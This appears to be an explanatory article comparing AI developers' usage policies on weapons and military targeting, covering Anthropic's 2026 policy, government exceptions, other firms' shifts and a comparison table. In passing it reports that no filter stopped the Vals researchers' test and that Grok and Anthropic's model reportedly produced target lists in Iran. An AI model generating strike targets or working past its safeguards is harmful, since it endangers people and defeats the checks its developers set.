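Anthropic published a new *Usage Policy* on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. The policy forbids users to design or modify weapons, to arm drones, or to develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also lists battlefield management among the forbidden ways of tracking people without their consent. An earlier version, kept by the monitoring site ConductAtlas, prohibited weapons and their delivery more generally. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of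 the changes as clarifications.

Anthropic can agree with a government on terms that differ from its public usage policy. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (16 March 2026) mentions foreign intelligence analysis as a use Anthropic may allow, while the ban on designing or using weapons remains. In practice, intelligence analysis is hard to separate from targeting, because a model may produce the same paragraph whether the user wants to find out what is in a building or put that building on a strike list.

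Other developers have moved towards military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. xAI's Grok is part of Maven, according to Woodcock and Dorsey.

| Developer | Public position | Known or reported military role |
|---|---|---|
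| Anthropic | Bans weapons work and targeting software; governments may get other terms | Flagged potential targets in Iran |
| OpenAI | Prohibits targeting with its public models; no general military ban since 2024 | Separate terms for government versions possible |
| Google | Models not intended for targeting; no weapons pledge since 2025 | Separate terms for government versions possible |
| Meta | Llama open to US defence agencies since 2024 | Depends on what agencies build with it |
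| xAI | No reply to questions about the Vals test | Grok reportedly generated 2,000 targets in Iran |

A written ban also depends on enforcement. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend accounts, but no filter stopped the Vals researchers. An army that dislikes one developer's terms can turn to another, so a single company's ban may not affect the army's strikes. A legal requirement would bind every supplier and the army itself, but the states that met in Geneva have given themselves until 2028 to propose one, and it would cover only autonomous weapons.
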